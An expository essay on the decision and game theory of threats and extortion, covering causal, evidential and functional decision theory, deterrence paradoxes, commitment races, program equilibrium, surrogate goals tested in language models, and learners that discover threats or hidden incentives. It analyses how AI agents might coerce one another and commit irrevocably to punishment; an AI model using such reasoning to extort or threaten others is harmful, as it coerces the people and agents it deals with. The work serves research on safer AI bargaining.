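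The evidential result depends on A's ignorance about itself. If A already knew s, it would learn nothing about B from tonight's venue, and it would be indifferent under evidential decision theory too. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses it to argue that causal and evidential reasoning rarely lead to different choices in everyday life.

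Evidential decision theory's recommendations can also depend on a correlation when nobody is predicting anything. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, at least in its simplest form, recommends not smoking, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend smoking, since neither a person's action nor their decision rule affects whether they have the lesion.

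In the payment example, A sees B's choice before it acts. Intervening on A's action doesn't change U_A. Conditioning on the action doesn't change U_A's expected value either, because U_A depends only on B's choice, which A already knows. Causal and evidential decision theory are therefore indifferent between A's actions. Functional decision theory compares whole rules without taking B's choice as given. It selects the threat, which is worth 3, over the other three deterministic rules, which are worth 0.

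| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Matching game | Payment example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Town 1 | Indifferent |
| Functional | One box | One box | Town 1 | Threat |

These results don't depend on the logical notion of causation. MacDermott and colleagues also define an updateless causal decision theory, which uses the formula E[U | do(D̃)] in an ordinary causal graph and agrees with functional decision theory in all four columns. The two theories disagree when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program with identical code. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating because the same function produces both choices, while updateless causal decision theory recommends defecting because physically changing one program doesn't change the other.

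It does matter that A chooses a whole rule. In Yudkowsky and Soares's original version, an agent chooses only its response to the situation it is in. Suppose A never harms anyone and B refuses. If A changes its response to a refusal, its rule becomes the threat, "harm B only after a refusal", and its expected utility rises from 0 to 3. But suppose A's rule is to harm B only after a payment. Changing its response to a refusal gives "always harm", changing its response to a payment gives "never harm", and both rules have an expected utility of 0. A would have to change both responses at once to reach the threat.

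The theories also require different evidence. An experimenter who secretly assigned A's actions at random would find that the actions had no effect on U_A. If the experimenter instead assigned A's rules at random and let B adapt to each, the threat would raise U_A by 3.

If carrying out the threat lowers A's utility, causal and evidential decision theory are no longer indifferent about whether to do it. Suppose that harming B lowers A's utility by 1, and that B means to pay but fails to one time in ten. Under functional decision theory, the threat has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6, so the theory still recommends it. If B doesn't pay, harming B gives A −1 and leaving B alone gives A 0, so causal and evidential decision theory recommend leaving B alone. If B knows that A follows either of these two theories, B never pays and A gets 0.

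Defenders of functional decision theory can point out that 2.6 is more than 0. Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that, once B has refused, A can no longer choose between 2.6 and 0, only whether to lose 1.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, but that the answer isn't always to take both boxes. Neal thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and the simulated agent's choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. An agent couldn't tell whether it was the real one or the simulated one, so causal decision theory would recommend taking one box.

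The same reasoning could apply to threats. Suppose B decides whether to pay by simulating how A would react to a refusal. When A sees a refusal, it may then be the simulation, in which case harming B causes the real B to pay. If A is the simulation with probability x, and cares equally about the real A's payoff whether or not it is the simulation, harming B has an expected value of 3x − (1 − x). This is positive when x is above one quarter, so even a causal decision theorist could have reason to carry out the threat.

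### Carrying out a threat that has failed

During the Cold War, philosophers debated a similar question about nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It can't bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or espionage. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

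Kavka derived three paradoxes from such cases. It can be right to form an intention to do something wrong, if the intention is likely to prevent a disaster and unlikely to lead to the act. But a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. It may therefore be right for a good agent to corrupt itself, for example through a re-education programme that would make it willing to retaliate.

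Kavka attributed the gap between the intention and the act to the intention's "autonomous effects", which don't depend on anyone carrying it out. A's rule affects U_A in the same way. Kavka's moral argument doesn't help A, who wants money and isn't trying to prevent a crime, but A faces a parallel problem about rationality. If harming B doesn't reduce U_A, a self-interested A can easily form the intention, but if it reduces U_A by 1, A has to intend something that it expects to have good reason not to do.

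David Gauthier argued in 1984 that carrying out the threat can be rational too. In MacIntosh's summary of the argument (*Retaliation Rationalized*, 1991), the intention is rational because forming it maximises the agent's expected utility, and a rational intention makes the intended act rational. Dworkin (*Nuclear Intentions*, 1985) took a similar view of legitimacy, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

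David Lewis (1984) disagreed in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. He accepted that forming the intention to retaliate could be rational but denied that this made retaliation rational. He saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, and one can judge each on its merits.

Gauthier later withdrew part of his argument. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) applies a revised account to Kavka's puzzle, in which a rich man will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. Gauthier thinks it is rational to drink the toxin, because someone who forms the intention and acts on it ends up better off than someone who never formed it. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass this test. If B refuses, punishing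 B leaves A with −1, whereas A would have had 0 if it had never made the threat.

The test also rules out some useful promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer wants a neighbour's help with the harvest in exchange for helping the neighbour later. The exchange will be worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An unconditional promise is worth 6.4 to him on average, but if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so he can't sincerely make it. He could make a promise that commits him to help only if he is lucky, but that promise is worth 8 to the neighbour, who gets 9 by refusing to help, so they don't cooperate.

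Gauthier allows some threats to count as rational again by applying the test to policies. Suppose A threatens ten people, nine pay, giving A 27, and the tenth refuses. If A loses 1 by punishing the tenth, it ends up with 26, more than the 0 it would have had without the policy, so punishing is rational. If A loses 100 by punishing, it ends up with −73, and punishing is irrational. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out after it fails would lose more than the whole policy gains, and thinks a rational agent can't sincerely make one. He adds that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people, who might adopt a policy of resisting them.

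But A keeps the 27 whether or not it punishes the tenth person. Parfit (2001) makes this kind of objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He asks why someone should act on a disposition that will now kill him merely because it once saved his life. In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats won't work. Taking the drug is rational, but while the man is insane he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit finds it hard to believe that this is rational just because it results from a useful disposition.

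Gauthier also argued that we should accept his theory of rationality because accepting it would make our lives go better. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful even if it is false. He credits Shelly Kagan with another objection to the original form of Gauthier's argument, which used the standard self-interest theory to recommend Gauthier's theory. The two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for Gauthier's.

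MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, objects that, under Gauthier's revised theory, people who want to prevent massive harm can't deter it because they are so averse to harm. MacIntosh proposes that an agent change its goals when this would serve its existing goals. In the payment example, A would make itself want to punish refusals. This would change its utility function so that harming B after a refusal would be its best response.

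Lewis considered a similar idea in a footnote. If someone gives himself a desire to retaliate, retaliating satisfies that desire but may still work against his other desires. An A that wants to punish refusals but wants money more would have the same conflict.

Lewis and Parfit have the better argument about the act of carrying out the threat. A's original goals give it a reason to be an agent that punishes refusals, but no reason to punish a refusal that nobody else will learn about. Still, all these writers agree that it can be rational to become an agent that would carry out the threat. That is enough to explain why A would adopt the threatening rule, provided that A can become such an agent before B chooses.

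### Choosing a rule and making a commitment

A causal decision theorist can also threaten B by making a commitment. If A can sign a binding contract before B chooses, signing is an action that causes B to pay. A gets 3 by signing and 0 by not signing, so causal decision theory recommends signing. Once A has signed, it no longer has to decide whether punishing B is rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal decision theorist who is offered two binding commitments. The first, which takes effect before the prediction, is to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. The second is to refuse to smoke in the lesion problem. The agent accepts the first because it makes the million more likely, and rejects the second because it has no effect on cancer. They argue that functional agents don't need such commitments, because they can always act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act.

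The question matters when A has had no chance to commit. Suppose B can predict A's rule from its character or its program, and harming B lowers A's utility by 1. B refuses if A is a causal decision theorist, who would not punish a refusal, but gives in if A is a functional agent, who would. If B can't predict or observe A's rule, the rule doesn't affect what B does, and a threat that would lower A's utility to carry out isn't worth making under either theory. MacDermott and colleagues expect prediction to be especially relevant to AI systems, since other agents may be able to inspect their code.

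DiGiovanni argues that causal decision theorists needn't do worse than agents who follow functional decision theory, because they can make commitments whenever this would influence others. A commenter called interstice replied that agents who did this would in effect be acting on a theory like functional decision theory. DiGiovanni answered that they would still behave differently when a commitment couldn't influence anyone. In this view, competition favours agents whose observable dispositions make others treat them well, but not agents who accept a loss because doing so would have helped them if somebody had been watching.

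Repeated play reduces the disagreement further. A causal decision theorist has an ordinary reason to punish a refusal if doing so builds a reputation that brings in later payments greater than the loss from punishing. The theories still differ on whether to punish a refusal that no later target will hear about.

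## How can the target resist?

A threat gains A nothing if B refuses no matter what A does. In the payment example, A is then indifferent between its four rules, so it has no reason to threaten B or to spare it. From here on, we assume that harming B lowers A's utility by 1. If A knows that B will refuse, its best option is then to leave B alone, and B ends up with 0 instead of the −2 it gets by paying.

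B's policy of refusal works much like A's threat. Once A has irrevocably adopted the threat, B loses 5 by refusing but only 2 by paying. B gains from its policy only if A takes the policy into account when choosing its own rule. The influence runs along B̃ → Ã → A → U_B.

### A loop between the two rules

The arrow B̃ → Ã was missing when harming B made no difference to A. It appears once A loses by harming B. If B's rule is to pay, the threat is a best response for A, since A never has to carry it out. If B's rule is to refuse, the threat leaves A with −1, so "never harm" is better. A's rule therefore depends on B's, at least if A only has to play best responses. (Under subgame perfection, A would never harm B in either case.) B's rule still depends on A's, so the mechanised graph contains a loop between Ã and B̃.

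This loop has several solutions. In one, A threatens B and B pays, and in others, B refuses and A does no harm.

Other loops have no solution, meaning that no pair of deterministic rules is consistent with how both agents respond to each other. Suppose B is defiant, giving A money if A makes no threat but refusing if A does, and A adopts the threat whenever B's rule is to pay and drops it whenever B's rule is to refuse. If A threatens, B refuses, so A drops the threat. B then pays, so A threatens again.

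*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes how players' conditional commitments can fail to determine the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. If each player commits to matching what the other does, they may both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

### Who commits first?

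When the loop has several solutions, an agent can select the one it prefers by committing to its rule before the other agent does. The table gives both agents' utilities, A's first, for each combination of committing and staying free.

| | B is free to pay | B has committed to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A has made no commitment | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A has committed to the threat | 3, −2 | −1, −5 |

If B sees that A has committed, B pays. If A sees that B has committed, A makes no threat. If both commit without seeing the other's commitment, A carries out the threat, and both end up worse off than if B had paid.

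Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions will tend to race in this way. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, but also give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. A target can escape by committing first. Which commitment counts as first depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time, so an agent that commits later can still win if its opponent predicted the commitment.

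The race also rewards agents for committing before they have thought things through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses a rival formula for a fair division. Years later they meet and end up at war, although both meant only to protect themselves.

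A commitment that A can't see does B no good. It doesn't change what A does, and it costs B an extra 3 whenever A makes a threat. A's calculation depends on how likely it thinks it is that B has committed. If that probability is y, the threat is worth

3(1 − y) − y = 3 − 4y

to A, which is positive when y is below 0.75. A therefore gains on average by threatening strangers even if most of them have committed to refusing.

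Agents could make their commitments revocable, but this may leave them open to exploitation. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), considers two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same. They could instead promise to back down if they discover a clash, but then either might exploit the other's promise by demanding more.

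B could also try not to hear the threat. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes agents who close the channel through which they learn of each other's commitments, to show that a commitment can't influence them. In the mechanised graph, this removes the arrow Ã → B̃. Closing the channel protects B if A knows it is closed. If A doesn't know, it may commit to the threat anyway, and B then refuses without realising that it will lose 5.

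### Should B ever give in?

Functional decision theory recommends the rule with the best effects, so it seems to tell B always to refuse, provided that A adapts to B's rule. Some of its supporters conclude that agents who follow it would never give in to threats and would therefore rarely receive any.

B can sometimes pay and still make threats unprofitable. If B pays with probability r when A threatens it, A expects 3r − (1 − r), which is negative when r is below one quarter. B can pay almost a quarter of the time without giving A a reason to threaten it. If A threatens it anyway, B loses less on average than if it always refused. If A lost 100 instead of 1 by harming B, B could pay 97% of the time. If A lost nothing, as in the original payment example, any chance of payment would make the threat worthwhile.

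*how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends giving in to threats only to the extent that doing so doesn't encourage them. In a discussion of the proposal, a defender explains that agents who follow it would still pay their rent. A landlord evicts a non-paying tenant to let the flat to somebody else, so the prospect of eviction is a warning in Schelling's sense and not a threat.

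If A has made itself unable to back down, the same defender compares it to a boulder. The defender's advice is to get out of the way of a natural boulder, but not of an agent that turned itself into one because it expected others to move. B can follow this advice only if it knows how A came to adopt its rule, because a deliberate coercer and an accidental one behave identically once their rules are fixed.

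DiGiovanni rejects the conclusion that a policy of refusal is enough to prevent threats. The argument for that conclusion assumes that A will choose its best response to B's policy. But B doesn't choose its own policy as a best response to A's, because that would let A exploit it, and A can decline to best-respond to B for the same reason. If A thinks that most targets give in to unconditional threats, it may commit to such a threat without checking which kind of target B is.

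A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out leaves A worse off, although B might argue that a clever A would not have made it. DiGiovanni distinguishes between what is best in hindsight and what is best given an agent's uncertainty when it commits. If there is a 50% chance that B refuses, the threat is worth 1 to A on average, even though A will regret it half the time.

DiGiovanni also doubts that A and B could avoid the clash by both following functional decision theory, because two agents can share a decision theory and still model the situation differently, start from different beliefs or notice different evidence. Choosing rules without taking observations into account doesn't remove the problem either. If both agents ignore information about the other's demands so that the other can't use it against them, they still face a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards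 each other and each has a reason to keep going if they expect the other to swerve. The two agents' expectations may differ.

Refusal can fail, as these objections show, but it may still be a good policy. Suppose 100 agents could threaten B, and all would do so if they knew B would pay. B then loses 200 if its policy is to pay. If its policy is to refuse, it loses 150 if 30 of the agents have committed to the threat without looking at B's policy, and 250 if 50 have. With these payoffs, refusing is better for B if it reduces the number of threats by more than 60%.

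Reputation strengthens the case for refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the most important effect of giving in is encouraging others to try extortion. B loses 3 more by refusing one threat than by giving in, so refusing is better for B if it prevents two later threats that B would have given in to. But A also has a reputation to protect, so both agents may have a reason to hold out.

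### Commitments that depend on each other

B could do more than refuse if its rule could depend on A's rule, and A's on B's. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a model of this called program equilibrium. Each of two players submits a computer program, which reads the other player's program and then outputs a strategy for its owner. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects, so a player who submits anything else loses the other's cooperation.

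Conditional commitments can be circular. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. They avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of the resulting action, and by requiring it to specify a response to every commitment the other player might make. For instance, a shop may promise to match the price printed in its competitor's advertisement, because that price is fixed in advance.

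With suitable commitments available, they prove that any feasible outcome of a two-player game can be an equilibrium, provided that it is individually rational for both players. This means that each player gets at least its minimax value, the most it can secure when the other player tries to hold it down:

min over σ_−i of max over σ_i of u_i(σ_i, σ_−i),

where σ_i is player i's strategy, σ_−i is the other player's, and u_i is player i's utility. Players may also decline to commit. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, after an older result about repeated games.

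B gets little protection from the theorem. A can hold B down to −5 by always harming it, while B can hold A down to 0 by refusing. Any outcome that gives A at least 0 and B at least −5 can therefore be an equilibrium.

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | Possible equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B never pays, A does no harm | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| B pays half the time, A does no harm | 1.5 | −1 | Yes |
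| B always pays, A does no harm | 3 | −2 | Yes |
| B always pays, A harms it half the time | 2.5 | −4.5 | Yes |
| B always pays, A always harms it | 2 | −7 | No |
| B never pays, A always harms it | −1 | −5 | No |

In the second row, the agents reach a compromise. B's program pays half the time if A's program accepts this, and otherwise refuses. A's program leaves B alone if B's program offers those terms, and otherwise always harms B. Neither agent can gain by changing its program, so this is an equilibrium. The fourth row is an equilibrium for the same reason, although it requires B's program to refuse to pay an A that harms B less often, which makes no sense as a plan for B.

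Conditional commitments therefore rule out threats that end in certain harm, but they allow B to pay under threat. They exclude even the last row only in equilibrium, when each agent's program is a best response to the other's. If B submits a program that always refuses, and A, expecting B to pay, submits one that punishes every refusal, B's program will still refuse and A's will still punish the refusal.

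Harm can also result from private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when players know things that others don't, conditional commitments can achieve only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. Sometimes none of these outcomes is efficient, meaning that no alternative would be better for one player without being worse for another. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) also let players commit to reveal information only if the other player's commitment meets certain conditions. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the players can then reach outcomes that are efficient given all the facts. In some of their examples, the ability to reveal information unconditionally would not be enough.

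For example, suppose that 20% of targets have defences that reduce the harm from 5 to 1. These targets refuse to pay 2, and A loses 1 by punishing them. A well-defended B would like to prove that threatening it is pointless, but the proof might show A how to get past its defences. With conditional disclosure, B can reveal its defences only to a program that is bound to use the information solely to withdraw the threat. A and B then each avoid a loss of 1. The other 80% of targets still pay. Their payments are Pareto efficient, because any outcome that is better for B is worse for A.

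### Surrogate goals

Instead of trying to prevent threats, B can try to make them harmless when they fail. B delegates its decision to an agent and gives that agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that B doesn't care about, so that A will threaten that goal instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

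Suppose B's agent cares as much about stopping A from burning 1 unit of A's own money as it does about stopping A from harming B. A can now threaten to burn the money unless the agent pays. The agent pays because, as before, it prefers a loss of 2 to a loss of 5. If the payment fails to arrive one time in ten, A averages 2.6 with either threat. B averages −2.3 if A threatens to harm it, but −1.8 if A threatens to burn money, because B loses nothing when A carries out that threat.

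This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Unlike a policy of refusal, it takes nothing away from A, and the agents don't have to agree on what is fair. But B still pays when the threat succeeds.

A surrogate goal works only if the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary threat that A would lose as much by carrying out. If the agent gave in to only half of surrogate threats, A would average 1 from them and would go back to threatening B directly. If the two kinds of threat were exactly equivalent, A would have no reason to prefer either, so DiGiovanni suggests arranging for A to lose slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat than by carrying out an ordinary threat with the same effect.

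A also has to believe that B's agent has the surrogate goal. If A doesn't believe this, it will threaten B directly. Baumann points out that B is then no worse off than it would be without the surrogate goal, because its agent still cares about the original goal too.

The most difficult condition is that B must not use its protection to bargain harder. Once failed threats no longer hurt B, B might tell its agent to refuse more threats, and A would then lose by accepting the arrangement. DiGiovanni discusses two ways to rule this out. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part satisfies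 participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would stay out, it violates foreknowledge independence.

It is an open question which of these A should insist on. If A should insist on foreknowledge independence, B probably has to adopt the surrogate goal before it decides how to respond to threats. When B makes that decision, it then already has something to lose if a surrogate threat is carried out, so it has no reason to become more stubborn.

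Agents may not adopt a safe Pareto improvement even when one exists, because they prefer different ones or worry that the other side will respond by demanding more. DiGiovanni describes conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, but the existing proof assumes that the agents commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. Finding an improvement can also be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) shows that an efficient algorithm can decide whether one exists in some settings, but that the problem is NP-hard in others, so no fast general method is known for those.

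### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is that the company will spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is that it will burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money to bake pineapple pizzas.

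The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could either give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. Before testing, they had to adjust the basic instructions because some models never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones.

They compared four methods:

- a single prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
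- fine-tuning, which trains the model to respond to surrogate threats as it previously responded to ordinary ones;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the translation;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Each step of the procedure runs in a separate conversation, so the one in which the model chooses whether to give in doesn't include the fact that the original threat was harmless. If detection and translation were perfect, the model's answers would be identical to its usual ones.

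Fine-tuning came closest to reproducing the models' usual responses, with the three-step procedure close behind and the single prompt much worse. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training it on its own earlier answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4. The three-step procedure worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

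A surrogate goal should not affect what an agent does when nobody is threatening it. For example, an agent that cares about preventing money from being burned should not start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but faced no threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The single prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The researchers favour the three-step procedure because it was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects.

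These models were already old when the paper appeared, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. A more important limitation is that no other agent made the threats. The experiments show that a model can respond to surrogate threats much as it responds to ordinary ones, but they don't test whether a coercer would believe this and threaten the surrogate goal instead. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also expect surrogate goals to be harder to define when the target can do more than give in or refuse. For instance, a business facing a negative advertising campaign could run positive advertisements, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

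## Would a learner that treats others as fixed discover the threat?

Many reinforcement learners treat other agents as part of a fixed environment and don't account for how those agents might respond to a change in the learner's decision rule. Suppose A learns this way in the original payment example, where harming B doesn't affect A's utility.

### A gradient of zero

A policy-gradient learner changes its rule in small steps, in whichever direction most increases its expected utility. If B pays with a fixed probability r, A's expected utility is 3r under every rule. With p and q again the probabilities that A harms B after a refusal and after a payment,

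∂EU_A/∂p = 0 and ∂EU_A/∂q = 0

for all values of p, q and r. The learner therefore has no direction in which to move.

In practice, learners estimate the gradient from samples, which adds noise. A standard method, REINFORCE, makes each action more likely in proportion to the utility that follows it. Write q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let α be the learning rate. After a payment, A gets 3, and θ changes by

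3α(1 − q) if A harms B, which has probability q
−3αq if A leaves B alone, which has probability 1 − q

These changes average to zero, but no single one is zero, so q wanders. After a refusal, A gets 0 whatever it does, so p does not change.

This noise can matter if B responds to A's rule. Suppose A happens to start with a threat. While B pays, q changes at random, and if it comes within 0.4 of p, B stops paying. A's utility is then 0, so its rule stops changing and the threat doesn't return. We can describe the same game with a different zero point by counting a payment as 0 and a refusal as −3. Then p changes at random while B refuses, and A's rule stops changing once B starts to pay. Noise tends to destroy the threat in the first version and preserve it in the second, although the expected gradient is zero in both. Many learners reduce noise by subtracting their average utility in each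 situation, and such a learner's rule wouldn't change at all.

Q-learning, another common method, estimates how much each action is worth in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If A counts only the current round, both of its actions after a payment are worth 3. If its estimates start at 0, the estimate for the first action it tries rises above the other, and A sticks with that action. If they start at 5, each action's estimate falls when A tries it, so A keeps switching. After a refusal, estimates that start at 0 never change, so A's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

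Whether A makes B pay therefore depends heavily on where A starts. If p and q start at random values, A has an 18% chance of making B pay, as we calculated earlier. If A starts by choosing between its actions with equal probability, p and q are both 0.5 and B refuses.

### Unrolling the game over time

The result changes if A cares about later rounds. Let A₁ and B₁ be the agents' decisions in round 1, and A₂ and B₂ their decisions in round 2. If B learns from what happened to it in round 1, there is a path from A's first action to its later utility:

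A₁ → B₂ → U_A₂

A's decision has no effect on its utility within a round, but it does have one across rounds.

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues show how to turn a repeated game like this one into the single-round graph. In their example, a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option X and receives a reward U. Its rule in round 2, X̃₂, depends on what it chose and received in round 1. They first marginalise the round 1 variables, which means removing them from the graph while keeping any influence that passed through them. The path Ũ₁ → U₁ → X̃₂ becomes the arrow Ũ₁ → X̃₂. They then merge each mechanism with its counterpart in the other round. Observing the merged X̃ means observing the rule in round 2, while intervening on it means setting the rule in both rounds. This gives the usual arrow Ũ → X̃ from the reward's mechanism to the learner's rule.

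We can do the same with the payment example. The long game contains the path

Ã₁ → A₁ → B̃₂ → B₂ → U_A₂

Marginalising A₁ gives Ã₁ → B̃₂ → B₂ → U_A₂, and merging the rounds gives Ã → B̃ → B → U_A. When B learns about the threat from experience, A's rule therefore influences B's rule through the combined effect of A's past actions. The short graph leaves those actions out because it describes play after learning has settled, when one more punishment has little or no effect on B's rule.

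A learner can therefore find the threat without knowing that B is an agent. It only needs to learn that punishing refusals tends to lead to payments later, as a gardener might learn that pruning leads to more fruit.

### Horizon, exploration and the speed of B's learning

How easily A learns this depends partly on how quickly B learns. Suppose A never harms B after a payment, and B keeps an estimate of the probability that A will harm it after a refusal. Each time it refuses, B moves the estimate a fraction λ of the way towards 1 if A harms it and towards 0 if A doesn't. B pays once the estimate exceeds 0.4. After n punished refusals in a row, an estimate that started at 0 is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

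Suppose also that A loses 1 by harming B, and values utility t rounds from now at γᵗ times its face value, where γ is its discount factor. Punishing n refusals and then collecting payments for ever is worth

−(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + 3(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = (4γⁿ − 1) / (1 − γ)

to A. This is positive when γⁿ is above one quarter.

| B's learning rate λ | Punishments needed before B pays | Discount factor above which A gains |
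|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.97 |

The slower B learns, the further ahead A has to look. If harming B doesn't lower A's utility, any γ above 0 is enough in principle, but the gain may be too small to notice. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 3 that comes after 51 punishments is worth only 0.014 to A when it starts punishing.

A also has to punish refusals often enough to see the benefit. Suppose it normally leaves B alone but chooses at random 10% of the time, so that it harms B after 5% of refusals. The chance that it punishes five refusals in a row is about one in three million. A learner that tries out whole rules, keeping each for many rounds before comparing them, would find the threat much sooner, because there are only four deterministic rules. But if A switches rules faster than B can learn them, B sees only their average, which is to harm B half the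 time whatever B does.

Finding the threat is also easier if B responds gradually. Suppose B pays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better off B estimates it would be if it paid than if it refused. If B expects no harm, d is −2 and B pays 12% of the time. With λ = 0.1, a single punishment raises that to 18%, which gives A an extra 0.19 in the next round. With λ = 0.01, the extra is only 0.016, which A could easily miss among the random variation in payments.

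Once both agents have learned the threat, it can last. Suppose B pays as long as A has punished every refusal, but never pays again if A leaves one unpunished. After a refusal, A loses 1 by punishing B but keeps future payments worth 3γ/(1 − γ), so punishing is better if γ is above one quarter. B pays because it prefers losing 2 to losing 5. The threat is therefore subgame perfect if the game is repeated with no known last round, although it is not in a single round. Dilip Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) develops the general idea that players who fail to carry out a punishment are punished themselves.

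But two agents who never threaten and never pay are also in equilibrium. The folk theorems for repeated games allow almost any individually rational outcome if the players are patient enough. They don't show which outcome learners will reach, so we need experiments.

### Short-sighted learners that exploit the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners designed to ignore the future exploit it anyway. Their agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action and receives these rewards:

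| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent 0.5 now but loses it 1 in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the agent's discount factor was 0, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperating here means a loss now and a gain later, as does punishing B when punishment lowers the punisher's utility. If cooperating involved no immediate loss, the agent would be what Krueger and colleagues call "myopically indifferent", like A in the original payment example.

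Ordinary REINFORCE learners almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still ignored the future, but those that had been cooperating tended to have higher rewards when the algorithm compared them. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the agents often learned to cooperate. The researchers also tried replacing the population with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1.

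The same kind of selection could spread threats, even though no individual learner has any reason to adopt one. If 100 copies of A start with random values of p and q, about 18 will make their targets pay once the targets have learned how those copies behave. Replacing the other copies with duplicates of the highest-earning ones would then make the threat more common.

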